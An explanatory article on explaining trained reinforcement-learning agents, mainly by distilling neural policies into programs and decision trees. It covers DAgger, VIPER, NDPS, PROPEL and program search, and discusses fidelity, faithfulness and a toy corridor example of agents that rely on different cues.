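# Explaining trained reinforcement-learning agents with programs, behaviour statistics and neuron-gradient embeddings

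## What is there to explain in a trained agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action in its environment (a game, a simulated robot, a set of traffic lights), the agent receives a numerical reward and faces a new situation. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which is in effect a long list of numbers. Anyone can run the network and watch what the agent does, but it is much harder to work out from the numbers why the agent does it.

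Three approaches in explainable reinforcement learning start from a trained policy. One rewrites the network as a short, human-readable program. Another computes statistics at each step of the agent's behaviour, such as its confidence or expected reward, and uses them to find the moments worth examining. The third combines the network's internal activity with a measure of how that activity affects the action, and encodes both as vectors so that researchers can measure how similar two pieces of behaviour are.

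### States, rewards and values

At step t the agent is in a state s_t and takes an action a_t. The environment returns a reward r_t, a single number, and moves to the next state s_{t+1}. The policy, written π, gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in state s; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Sometimes the agent receives only part of the state, such as the view from where it stands in a maze, and acts on this observation instead. A rollout is a recorded run of states, actions and rewards.

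Training aims at the return, the total of the rewards to come:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker route is worth slightly more. When γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

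The value V_π(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows π from there. Q_π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows π. V is therefore the average of Q over the actions, weighted by how often π takes each. The difference Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s), called the advantage, measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy does on average. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a strip of five cells, where entering either end cell finishes the episode and entering one of them earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and the best possible play, an agent in the middle cell has Q = 0.9 for a step towards the rewarded end and Q = 0.73 for a step away from it, because the detour adds two steps.

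V and Q are properties of a policy in an environment, and nobody knows them exactly in any environment of realistic size. A trained agent contains an estimate of them. The estimate can be wrong, particularly in out-of-distribution states (states unlike those in its training).

### Inside the network

An agent with few states and actions can use a table of Q-values, and a person can see why it prefers an action by looking up the row for that state. A table is not feasible when the state is an image, so the agent uses a neural network instead.

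A network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a simple function, often ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, n. The last layer produces a score z, which a function such as σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts to a probability between 0 and 1. The gradient ∂z/∂x is the rate at which z changes when an input x changes slightly, and ∂z/∂n is the corresponding rate for a neuron's activation. Training algorithms use gradients with respect to the weights to update them. Explanation methods mostly keep the weights fixed and measure how the output responds to inputs and neurons.

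The training algorithm determines which of these quantities a trained network provides. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, describes two well-known cases. In a Deep Q-Network (DQN), the network approximates Q, and the policy picks the action with the highest value. A3C trains a policy and a value function together. An explanation method that requires V or action probabilities will therefore suit some agents better than others.

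### Two agents in a corridor

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor with gaps in the floor. Its state consists of two numbers: g, the distance to the next gap (1, 2, 3 and so on), and p, which is 1 when a warning light is on and 0 when it is off. The agent can walk or jump, and it must jump when g = 1. Throughout training, the light works perfectly, so p = 1 exactly when g = 1.

Now take two agents with the same tiny network. It has two hidden units:

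n1 = ReLU(2 − g), which is 1 right before a gap and 0 everywhere else

n2 = ReLU(p), which is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off

The score is z = w1·n1 + w2·n2 − 2, and the agent jumps with probability σ(z). The gap agent has weights (w1, w2) = (4, 0), and the light agent has weights (0, 4). Since σ(2) is about 0.88 and σ(−2) is about 0.12, the two agents behave as follows.

| Situation | g | p | n1 | n2 | Gap agent jumps | Light agent jumps |
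|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, light on (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| No gap, light off (training) | 2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Gap, light has failed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| No gap, false alarm | 2 or more | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Training contains only the first two rows, where both agents follow the same policy. They have the same distribution of rollouts, the same average return, and the same true V and Q in every training state, so more episodes of the same kind would not help tell them apart. When the light fails, the gap agent behaves as before, while the light agent usually walks into the hole.

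The rewards don't favour either pair of weights, because any weights with w1 + w2 = 4 give identical behaviour in training. An agent with weights (2, 2) would jump at an unlit gap half the time. In real networks, far more mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of the field, cites work from 2018 and 2020 that attributed trained agents' failures to dependence on the wrong parts of the environment.

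### After training, or readable from the start

There are two broad ways to get an agent that people can understand, commonly called intrinsic and post-hoc. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, uses these terms. Intrinsic methods restrict the policy to a form that people can read, such as a program or a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on the state that ends in an action). Post-hoc methods apply a separate procedure to an already trained agent, typically a deep network that performs well but that nobody can read. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) puts a third group between these, in which the learning algorithm itself produces explanations during training. A user can then change the reward if the agent is maximising its return but breaking some other requirement.

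Programs fall on the border between intrinsic and post-hoc methods. *TREX* lists programmatic policies as intrinsic. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* defines post-hoc work as explaining a model without altering it, but excludes decision trees as a boundary case. Much depends on what happens to the network afterwards. If engineers discard it and run the program, the program is the policy, and whether it resembled the network no longer matters much. If they keep running the network and use the program to understand it, the program is a claim about the network that may be false and needs checking.

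One alternative is to build readable policies in the first place. Rudin argued for this in 2018, on the ground that such models explain themselves more faithfully than any later reconstruction can. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) caution in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that somebody has to verify. Their example is attention, a component of many language models that puts weights on the parts of the input. Researchers had taken those weights for a built-in explanation until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on them. In reinforcement learning, the problem can instead be size. Saulières describes a 2021 attempt by Varma to replace the network with a Tsetlin machine, whose policy is a set of logical clauses. Each clause was readable, but a good policy needed so many that it was not readable as a whole.

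### One action or the whole policy

In the literature, a local explanation answers a question about a particular action, such as "Why did the agent jump just now?", and a global explanation answers one about the agent's general behaviour, such as "When does this agent jump?" Milani and colleagues (2022), in a survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classify feature importance, which identifies the features of the state that mattered for a given action, as local. They describe policy-level explanations as conveying long-term behaviour through abstraction or representative examples. A separate category covers explanations of which past experiences, or which parts of the task such as its reward, led the agent to behave as it does.

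A global explanation in the form of a program also provides local ones, since a reader can follow the program for any given state. Building a global explanation from local ones takes more work. SHAP scores how much each feature of an input contributed to a model's output. Of the works that Saulières lists, 13 use it to explain single actions and 6 use it to explain whole policies, usually by computing the scores over all the states of one or more episodes and plotting them. Such a plot covers only the states that occurred, and in the corridor even a thousand episodes would contain no failed light.

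Saulières adds a level between policies and single actions, for explanations of a particular sequence of behaviour. He counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain actions and only 13 that explain sequences, with some works counted at more than one level. He guesses that sequences get little attention because the field took its habits from research on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. A classifier makes one decision at a time, so researchers can explain only a single decision or the whole model.

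### Where the three approaches stand

The survey appeared in October 2026 but covers papers only up to 2024. Saulières took papers from 12 earlier surveys, followed their citations and searched by keyword, without requiring a minimum number of citations.

Rewriting a network as a program produces what he calls a surrogate model, a readable substitute for an opaque policy. He counts 34 surrogate models, but his table lists 35, made up of 17 decision trees, 9 graphs, 5 programs, 2 sets of rules and 2 equations. Programs are a small minority, though they are not sharply distinct from trees. One of the five, a 2024 system called INTERPRETER, first fits a tree to the network's behaviour and then translates the tree's tests into the if-else statements of a Python program.

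By comparison, 54 works study policies that are readable by design. Twelve of them do not aim at interpretability: 8 of the 20 works on hierarchical policies, which split a task into sub-tasks, and 4 of the 10 on decision trees. Excluding them leaves 42, which makes the two traditions look closer in size.

The statistics of behaviour come under policy summaries, a group of 29. Of these, 13 pick out sequences of states and actions to show to a user, 8 pick out single critical states, 6 use SHAP and 2 compare policies. Sequeira and Gervasio's "interestingness elements", data gathered during a rollout on matters such as how often a situation occurs and how confident the agent is, belong to the first set. (Their 2023 framework turns up again under SHAP, so the 29 entries are 28 different works.)

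The survey has no separate category for vectors made from activations and gradients. The most similar works are in visual analysis, the smallest of the policy-level groups. Its 10 works comprise 5 visual toolkits, 2 works that plot measurements of behaviour, and 3 works from 2016 and 2019 that map the internal representations of DQNs trained on Atari video games. At the level of single actions, 7 works use gradients to draw saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that mattered for the action. *Graying the Black Box* by Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016) is the only paper in both groups, because it grouped states by their activations and also drew saliency maps. Of the three approaches, embedding activations and gradients therefore had the least prior work when selection for the survey closed.

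### True to the network, usable by a person

An explanation should be true to the network and useful to a person, but it can be one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg, who write about language processing, call the first property faithfulness, meaning how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

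An explanation can also be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text model by highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though every highlight is false as an account of what the model did.

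Saulières complains in the survey that only 55 of the 238 papers squarely within the field tested their method on users, and he thinks every method should at least be tested this way. He is surely right for the second demand, but a user study is the wrong test for the first, that an explanation match the network. People cannot tell by looking whether it does, because anyone who understood the network well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

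An explanation can also be faithful but unreadable, and this failure is easier to overlook. A printout of all the weights in a large network is perfectly faithful, but nobody can use it. Explanations become readable by leaving things out, so they lose some accuracy.

A common way to check faithfulness is to measure fidelity, the degree to which the explanation's predictions match what the policy does on a stated set of states. Fidelity is easy to compute for a program, which can run on the same states as the network. But it is evidence about reasoning only under an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The corridor agents act on different cues, and their predictions differ over the full four rows of the table, as the assumption requires. Over the two rows from training, however, their predictions are identical,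 so a fidelity score computed on training states cannot distinguish the agents, no matter how many rollouts it uses.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be faithful everywhere, because an explanation is an approximation and must be wrong on some inputs. They would rather judge faithfulness by degree, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input. Nobody has settled how to measure that degree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to rely on proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Narrowing the region does not always help either. As long as the light works, the rule "Jump when the gap is one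 step away" predicts both corridor agents equally well but gives the wrong reason for one of them.

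## How is a neural policy turned into a program?

Distillation automatically searches for a program that reproduces the actions of a trained network. The result might be something as small as "jump when the gap is one step away." Researchers call the network the oracle because the search can look up its action in any state.

### The loop

The first step is to choose a language for the programs. A language consists of primitives (the quantities a program can read, the actions it can return, tests such as "equals") and ways of combining them, such as if-then-else. For the corridor, a small language is enough: the variables g and p, whole numbers, the test "=", the words "and" and "or", and the form "if (test) then jump, else walk". The choice of language limits which rules the search can find. If the language left out p, no program could depend on the light, and the search would return a rule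 about gaps even for the light agent.

The rest is a loop:

1. Run the oracle in the environment and record each state together with the oracle's action.
2. Search the language for a program that reproduces these actions as closely as possible.
3. Run that program in the environment and record the states it reaches.
4. Compute the oracle's action in each of those states and add the new pairs to the data.
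5. Search again on the larger data set, and repeat from step 3 until the program stops improving or the rounds run out.

Collecting more data in steps 3 and 4 looks optional if the program already copies the oracle well on the oracle's own rollouts.

### Why the oracle's own rollouts are not enough

A program that disagrees with the oracle in a fraction ε of the states the oracle visits can make more than εT mistakes over an episode of T steps. The first mistake can lead to a state that the oracle never visited and that the program was not trained on, and the program may then keep making mistakes until the episode ends.

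Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound for this case. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be a policy's expected total cost over T steps. Then

J(program) ≤ J(oracle) + T²ε

Over T steps, the program is expected to disagree with the oracle εT times, and each disagreement can spoil up to T steps, so the extra cost is at most roughly εT × T. The bound is tight because in some problems the extra cost grows with the square of T. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a program that agrees with the oracle 99.9% of the time can have an extra cost of 10, out of a possible 100.

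The remedy in the same paper is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which is the loop above. Its advantage is that ε now refers to the states that the program itself visits. To see why this helps, imagine that the program acts for the first t steps and the oracle takes over for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the expected cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u, the most that a single wrong action can add when the oracle takes over immediately afterwards. Moving the handover all the way from the start of the episode to the end therefore gives

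J(program) ≤ J(oracle) + uTε

With u = 1, the extra cost in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. It also replaces ε with the error of the best single policy on all the states gathered over the rounds.

This result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the oracle can recover from the program's mistakes. If a single mistake forfeits the rest of the episode, as in the corridor when a fall ends the episode, u is of order T and the bound grows as T² again. The second is that the language contains a program that agrees with the oracle on nearly all the states gathered, because extra rounds cannot make up for a language that lacks one. The third is that the error is a strongly convex function of the policy's parameters, meaning it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Decision trees and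 programs do not satisfy this condition, so for them the improvement from εT² to εT is a good reason to use the loop but is not guaranteed.

Ross and colleagues showed this effect in experiments that used linear models instead of programs. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human demonstrated how to steer. Training the controller on more laps of human driving did not make it fall off the track less often, because the laps were all alike and contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 data points per round, the controller no longer fell off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning algorithm that always jumped well before an obstacle. A controller trained only on the planner's rollouts often got stuck against obstacles, a position the planner never got into.

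### VIPER: some mistakes cost more than others

DAgger counts all disagreements equally, but a few of them may decide the outcome of an episode. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example. States lie in a row, and the oracle walks left until it reaches one state where it must step down to collect a reward of T. A policy that always goes left agrees with the oracle everywhere except in that state, and earns nothing. One that always goes right disagrees with the oracle almost everywhere, but reaches another reward at the far end that is worth nearly as much as T. Choosing between these policies by their agreement with the oracle would therefore select the one that earns nothing.

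Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

V and Q here are the oracle's, so w(s) is the return lost by taking the worst action in s and then following the oracle. It is large in states where a wrong action is disastrous and close to zero where the action hardly matters. The weights replace the single worst-case constant u with this loss for each state.

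In each round, VIPER runs the latest tree, labels the states it reaches with the oracle's actions and adds them to the data. It then samples states from the data in proportion to their weights and fits a decision tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that grows a tree one test at a time. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performed best in validation. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for the weighted version of DAgger that VIPER builds on, but they say the bound does not extend to trees, because of the convexity condition.

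When an oracle has action probabilities but no Q-function, VIPER uses log π(a | s) in place of Q(s, a). Log-probabilities measure how strongly the network prefers an action, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters. In both of the corridor's training situations, each agent gives its preferred action a probability of 0.88 and the other action 0.12. The weight is therefore ln 0.88 − ln 0.12, or about 2, in both situations, even though walking into a hole is much worse than jumping for no reason.

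The trees matched or nearly matched their oracles on all four of these tasks.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Oracle's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balance a pole on a moving cart; maximum 200) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong (maximum 250) | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong (maximum 21) | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (make a simulated two-legged body run) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

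For Atari Pong, the oracle, a DQN, received the screen images, while the tree received positions and velocities extracted from them. The weighting reduced the number of nodes needed for a perfect score to about a tenth of the 7,967 that plain DAgger needed.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove things about them. They passed the 31-node tree for simplified Pong to Z3, a program that searches for violations of a stated property. Although the tree had a perfect score, Z3 found a violation in a few seconds. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. They fixed this by adding one test at the top of the tree, then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

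The network did not have this fault, although both it and the tree had perfect scores. That is good news for anyone who plans to run the repaired tree, but someone reading the original tree to learn about the network would have wrongly attributed the bug to the network.

Later papers criticise VIPER's trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that they are larger than necessary for the performance they reach. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that when no tree approximates the oracle well, the distilled tree performs poorly.

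*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the paper on INTERPRETER, argues that deep trees are not really readable. It counts a policy as interpretable only if a person can work through it in their head and predict what it will do. Nobody can do this with a tree of thousands of nodes, even though a person can list the tests that led to its action in any given state. By this standard, VIPER's three-node tree for cart-pole is interpretable, but its half-cheetah tree is not. INTERPRETER outputs its trees as Python code, which a programmer can edit directly.

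### NDPS: searching a richer language

A standard decision tree compares one number at a time with a threshold and returns a fixed action. This works when the actions are "up", "down" and "stay", but driving a car smoothly would take a great many branches. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) introduced an algorithm, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), and used a language whose programs can do arithmetic and refer back to earlier sensor readings.

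Such a language allows so many programs that a blind search is unlikely to find a good one. The user therefore supplies a sketch, a template that fixes the program's general form. For the car-racing simulator TORCS, the sketch specified a set of if-then-else branches, each ending in a PID controller. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula that computes an action from the gap between a sensor reading and its target, the sum of recent gaps, and how fast the reading is changing. The search had to find the conditions, targets and coefficients.

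NDPS starts from a pool of programs that roughly match the oracle and picks the one that earns the most reward. In each round it lists programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and tunes their numbers. It keeps the program e that minimises

Σ_h ‖e(h) − oracle(h)‖

the total distance between the program's actions and the oracle's over a set of sensor histories h. It also drives a lap with the current program and adds the histories from that lap to the set, labelled with the oracle's actions, as in DAgger. The search ends when the reward stops rising. NDPS is therefore not pure imitation, since the oracle guides the search but the reward determines which program comes out.

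The oracle was a network that controlled steering and acceleration using 29 sensor inputs. One of the acceleration programs that NDPS found reads only two of these sensors. If the car is almost exactly on the centre line of the track, the program uses a PID controller with a target engine speed of 0.44; otherwise it uses the same controller with a target of 0.40.

The programs drove more slowly than the network. On the track CG-Speedway-1, the network averaged 54.27 seconds per lap and the program 61.56. On Aalborg, a harder track, the network took 109.66 seconds and the program 158.87, which is 45% longer.

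Verma and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the sketch, 12 hours of searching found no program that could complete the race on either track. The same happened when they skipped the step of driving with the program to collect new histories. This is good evidence that the step matters for programs, even though DAgger's proof does not cover them. When they removed the oracle and searched on reward alone, they found a program that took 2:07.09 on the easier track and none for Aalborg.

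When the sketch allowed no branches, the lap time on CG-Speedway-1 rose by only 0.04 seconds. The if-then-else that a reader notices first in such a program may therefore have almost no effect on how the car drives.

In some respects the programs drove better than the network. Their steering was much smoother, with a standard deviation of 0.13 on CG-Speedway-1 against the network's 0.60. Verma and colleagues also tried each policy on two tracks it had not trained on. The network crashed on all four, and the programs finished every one. These are advantages if the aim is a good driver, but they are evidence against the programs as explanations of the network, because a program that gets round a bend where the network crashes is not describing what the network does there.

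### PROPEL: improving the program and the network together

NDPS and VIPER both copy a fixed oracle, which causes trouble if the oracle is bad or if no program can match it. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm called PROPEL that lets the oracle change as well. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a network by following gradients, but a program made of if-then-else branches may have no useful gradient. PROPEL gets round this by alternating between two steps:

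1. Add a small neural correction f to the current program π, so that the combined policy is h(s) = π(s) + λ·f(s), with λ a small constant. Keep π fixed and train f by gradient steps to earn more reward.
2. Find a new program that imitates h, using the DAgger loop with a program search inside it. This is the projection, which brings the policy back into the set of programs.

The next round starts from the new program. After K rounds, the average cost of the programs is expected to exceed that of the best possible program by an amount of order σ·√(1/K + δ) + β, where δ is the projection error, and σ and β measure the noise and bias in the gradients. The projection errors therefore do not accumulate over the rounds. But the proof assumes that cost is a convex function over the joint space of programs and networks, which is a strong assumption for a task like racing.

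Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL on five TORCS tracks with 25 random seeds. They compared it with NDPS, VIPER and a neural policy trained with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. One version of PROPEL produced programs like those of NDPS, and the other produced trees like those of VIPER. The table gives median lap times in seconds, and "crashed" means the policy failed to finish a lap on more than half the seeds.

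| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (DDPG) | 78.82 | 89.71 | 101.06 | crashed | crashed |
| NDPS program | 108.25 | 126.80 | 163.25 | crashed | crashed |
| PROPEL program | 93.67 | 119.17 | 147.28 | 124.58 | 256.59 |
| VIPER tree | 83.60 | 87.53 | 110.57 | crashed | crashed |
| PROPEL tree | 78.33 | 79.39 | 109.83 | 118.80 | 236.01 |

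On each track, NDPS and VIPER crashed on exactly the same proportion of seeds as the network, from 24% on G-Track to 92% on Alpine-2. Their programs imitate the network, so if it cannot finish a lap, they probably will not finish it either.

Part of PROPEL's large advantage comes from its starting point, a simple hand-written PID controller that never crashed but was very slow (313 seconds on G-Track). When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from DDPG networks instead, the resulting agents failed on several tracks. The comparison therefore shows that gradually improving a safe starting program works better than copying an unreliable network, but it is weaker evidence about which method would do better with a good oracle.

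PROPEL is also of limited use for explaining a network, because its final program imitates a combined policy that existed for only one round of the procedure, and there is no separate trained network for the program to explain. It is in effect a way to train readable policies.

### Learning the language along the way

In all of these methods, a person chooses the programs' building blocks in advance. In *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023) discovered some of the building blocks automatically by adapting DreamCoder, an existing system that writes programs and collects useful pieces of them in a library. Their oracles were agents trained on a maze and on miniature versions of the Atari games Asterix and Space Invaders.

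The starting language is very basic. A program can look up the object in a given grid cell, compare it with a wall or an empty cell, combine tests with "and", "or" and "not", and return an action. Each primitive begins with the same probability, and DreamCoder tries programs from most to least probable. A neural network trained on programs and the behaviour they produce then adjusts the probabilities so that DreamCoder tries promising programs sooner.

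After each search, DreamCoder looks for patterns that recur across the successful programs, turns each pattern into a named function and adds it to the language's library. Calling these functions makes long programs shorter, so the search can find programs that were previously too long to reach. In the maze, DreamCoder built 17 functions, one of which used seven earlier ones.

These programs explain only short fragments of an episode. The search could not find a program for a whole episode, so Eberhardinger and colleagues cut the rollouts into fragments, starting with three steps. They lengthened the fragments whenever the programs reproduced at least 10% of them, counting a fragment as reproduced if a single program gave the right action at every step. The longest fragments they could reproduce had about 50 steps, while full episodes had up to 1,000.

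For each fragment, Eberhardinger and colleagues could highlight the cells that the program checked and present them as the reasons for the agent's actions. They warn that such explanations can be wrong, and that programs for longer fragments are more reliable. The maze agent has three actions, so there are only 27 possible sequences of three moves. A search that tries thousands of programs can easily find one that produces the right sequence but checks the wrong cells.

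The follow-up, Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming*, replaced the search method and tested the new one on the maze. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, here 1,000, and repeatedly alters and recombines them at random, favouring those with high fitness:

fitness = 1 / (1 + N − n + 0.025 × size)

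N is the number of fragments, n is how many of them the program reproduces, and size is the number of language rules it uses. The last term penalises long programs. When the fragments get longer, the search continues from the existing population, whereas DreamCoder starts each search from scratch.

This made the method much faster. It took 14 minutes to work up from three-step fragments to ten-step fragments, while DreamCoder took 295 minutes. DreamCoder was still more accurate on fragments of up to about 35 steps, but genetic programming could reproduce fragments twice as long as the longest DreamCoder could.

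The growing library raised accuracy by almost 10% on the shortest fragments and mostly helped on fragments of up to 80 steps, but it made results worse on longer ones. When Eberhardinger and colleagues put no limit on the number of functions, the search did not even reach 45 steps. They suggest that functions learned on short fragments may rest on false explanations, which do not help with longer fragments. If so, the names in the library are not reliable evidence of the concepts the agent has learned.

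### Language models as program writers

A language model can also write the program. Eberhardinger and colleagues (2023) tested CodeT5, a 2021 model trained on computer code. They converted each fragment to text, with the grid as a string of digits followed by the agent's action, and trained CodeT5 to write a program that fits the fragment. They generated the training data by running 50,000 random programs in the environments. They then ran the programs CodeT5 wrote for an oracle's fragments and kept only those that reproduced every action.

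In the maze, the search-based methods solved fragments almost twice as long as CodeT5 could, but in Asterix all the methods did about equally well. Giving CodeT5 a growing library helped in the maze but hurt in the two Atari games, where the model used complicated library functions when the basic primitives would have been simpler.

The 2024 paper attributes CodeT5's limitations to the training data. It cites work in which a language model needed a million random programs to learn an even simpler language, 20 times as many as CodeT5 received, and notes that no programs in such a custom language exist online. The lack of online examples is less of a problem for a common language such as Python, which INTERPRETER uses for its output. CodeT5 is also an old and small model, so its scores are little evidence of what later language models could do.

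A better program writer would make the search faster and could handle longer episodes. But it would still choose programs by checking them against recorded actions, so it could not solve the problem that arises with this check in the corridor.

### Two programs that fit both agents

Apply the loop to either corridor agent. The two agents prefer the same action in every training state, and two short programs reproduce these preferred actions without a single error:

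- If g = 1, then jump, else walk.
- If p = 1, then jump, else walk.

For each agent, one of the programs names the right cue and the other names the wrong one.

Running the program to collect new states does not help. The light works no matter what the agent does, so neither program can reach a gap with the light off. Even a program that walked into every hole would only produce more states in which the light is right. DAgger's error is zero for both programs in the first round, and its bound correctly implies that both will perform as well as the oracle's preferred actions. The bound concerns performance, and relying on the wrong cue does not reduce performance as long as the light works.

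VIPER's weights make no difference either, because a program with no errors has none under any weighting. A preference for short programs doesn't help, since each program has one test and two outcomes. The size penalty in genetic programming is therefore the same for both, and a language with equal probabilities makes both equally likely. The choice then depends on details unrelated to how the agent works. CART picks a variable using its implementation's rule for ties. A system with a library may already have a function for "g = 1" from earlier fragments, which makes the first program shorter and easier to find.

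A preference for short programs can be misleading when an agent uses both cues. In training, the agent with weights (2, 2) prefers the same actions as the other two agents, so the search will again return one of the two short rules, neither of which correctly describes this agent.

One extra state, a gap with the light off (g = 1, p = 0), is enough to separate the gap agent from the light agent, because only the gap agent prefers to jump there. If this state is in the data, only the first program fits the gap agent and only the second fits the light agent. The query takes almost no effort, since anyone can run the network on any input. But the loop only collects states that the oracle or a program reaches, so somebody has to suspect the light and construct the state by hand. That is easy with two variables, but the racing network has 29 sensors, and nobody can try every combination of their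 readings.

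## How much does the program tell us about the network?

A distilled program can explain a network only if it matches the network and people can read it. Researchers measure both in several ways, which often give conflicting results.

### Three measures of fidelity

Fidelity usually means one of three quantities:

1. Agreement in the oracle's states: run the network, and count the fraction of its states in which the program picks the same action.
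2. Agreement in the program's states: run the program, and count the fraction of its states in which the network picks the same action.
3. Difference in return: run each of them for many episodes, and subtract the program's average return from the network's.

With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, exact matches are rare, so the first two measures become an average distance between the actions.

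Agreement of 99% is measured per step, so the program can still differ from the network at some point in most episodes. If errors are independent, the program matches the network throughout a 100-step episode with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) distilled networks that control a group of simulated drones into decision trees, which agreed with the networks on 97.9% of held-out data. An episode supplied about 100 states on average, so under the same assumption the trees would match the networks on all of them with probability 0.979^100, or about 0.12.

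Real errors are rarely independent, and the average doesn't show how they are spread across episodes. At 99% agreement, a 100-step episode contains one error on average. The program could make exactly one error in every episode and never match a whole episode, or it could make all its errors in 1% of the episodes and match the other 99% completely.

A program can agree with the network far less often in the states the program reaches than in the states the network reaches. Suppose the two disagree only at the first step of each of the network's 100-step episodes, so they agree in 99% of the network's states. If that first disagreement takes the program to a region the network never visits, and the program picks a different action from the network everywhere there, they agree in 0% of the program's states. Only agreement in every state the network can reach rules this out, because the program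 then never leaves those states.

An agreement figure also needs a baseline. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) compared programs for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which each player directs workers and soldiers. A program agreed with another chosen at random from the set on 73% of actions. Workers spend much of any match collecting resources, so policies with entirely different strategies can still agree on most actions. Comparing wins and losses can also mislead if the opponents are so weak that almost any policy beats them.

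Two policies can also earn the same return while behaving differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a small student project, distilled a network that balances a pole on a moving cart into a tree. The reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up, and both the network and the tree earned the maximum of 1,000 in every test episode. But the network held the pole almost upright with small, smooth corrections, while the tree kept reversing the force and the pole swung back and forth. (The swing size the paper reports is larger than the angle at which an episode ends, so it cannot be right, but the paper reports the same contrast in the forces.) Policies that act almost identically can earn different returns. In Bastani and colleagues' example, a policy that matched the oracle in every state but one earned nothing.

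Even perfect scores on all three measures don't establish why the network acts as it does. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to imitate an optimal policy for a taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They computed every state that each network could reach and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically. They also used gradients to rank the input features by importance, and these rankings differed from network to network. The differences look small, since the rankings printed in the paper all have the same five features at the top in varying order. When Gross and colleagues tested five of the 82 networks with seven jobs instead of five, the chance of completing them all ranged from 0 to 1. A program that perfectly fits one of the 82 on the original task fits all of them,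 so it cannot explain why their results differed with seven jobs.

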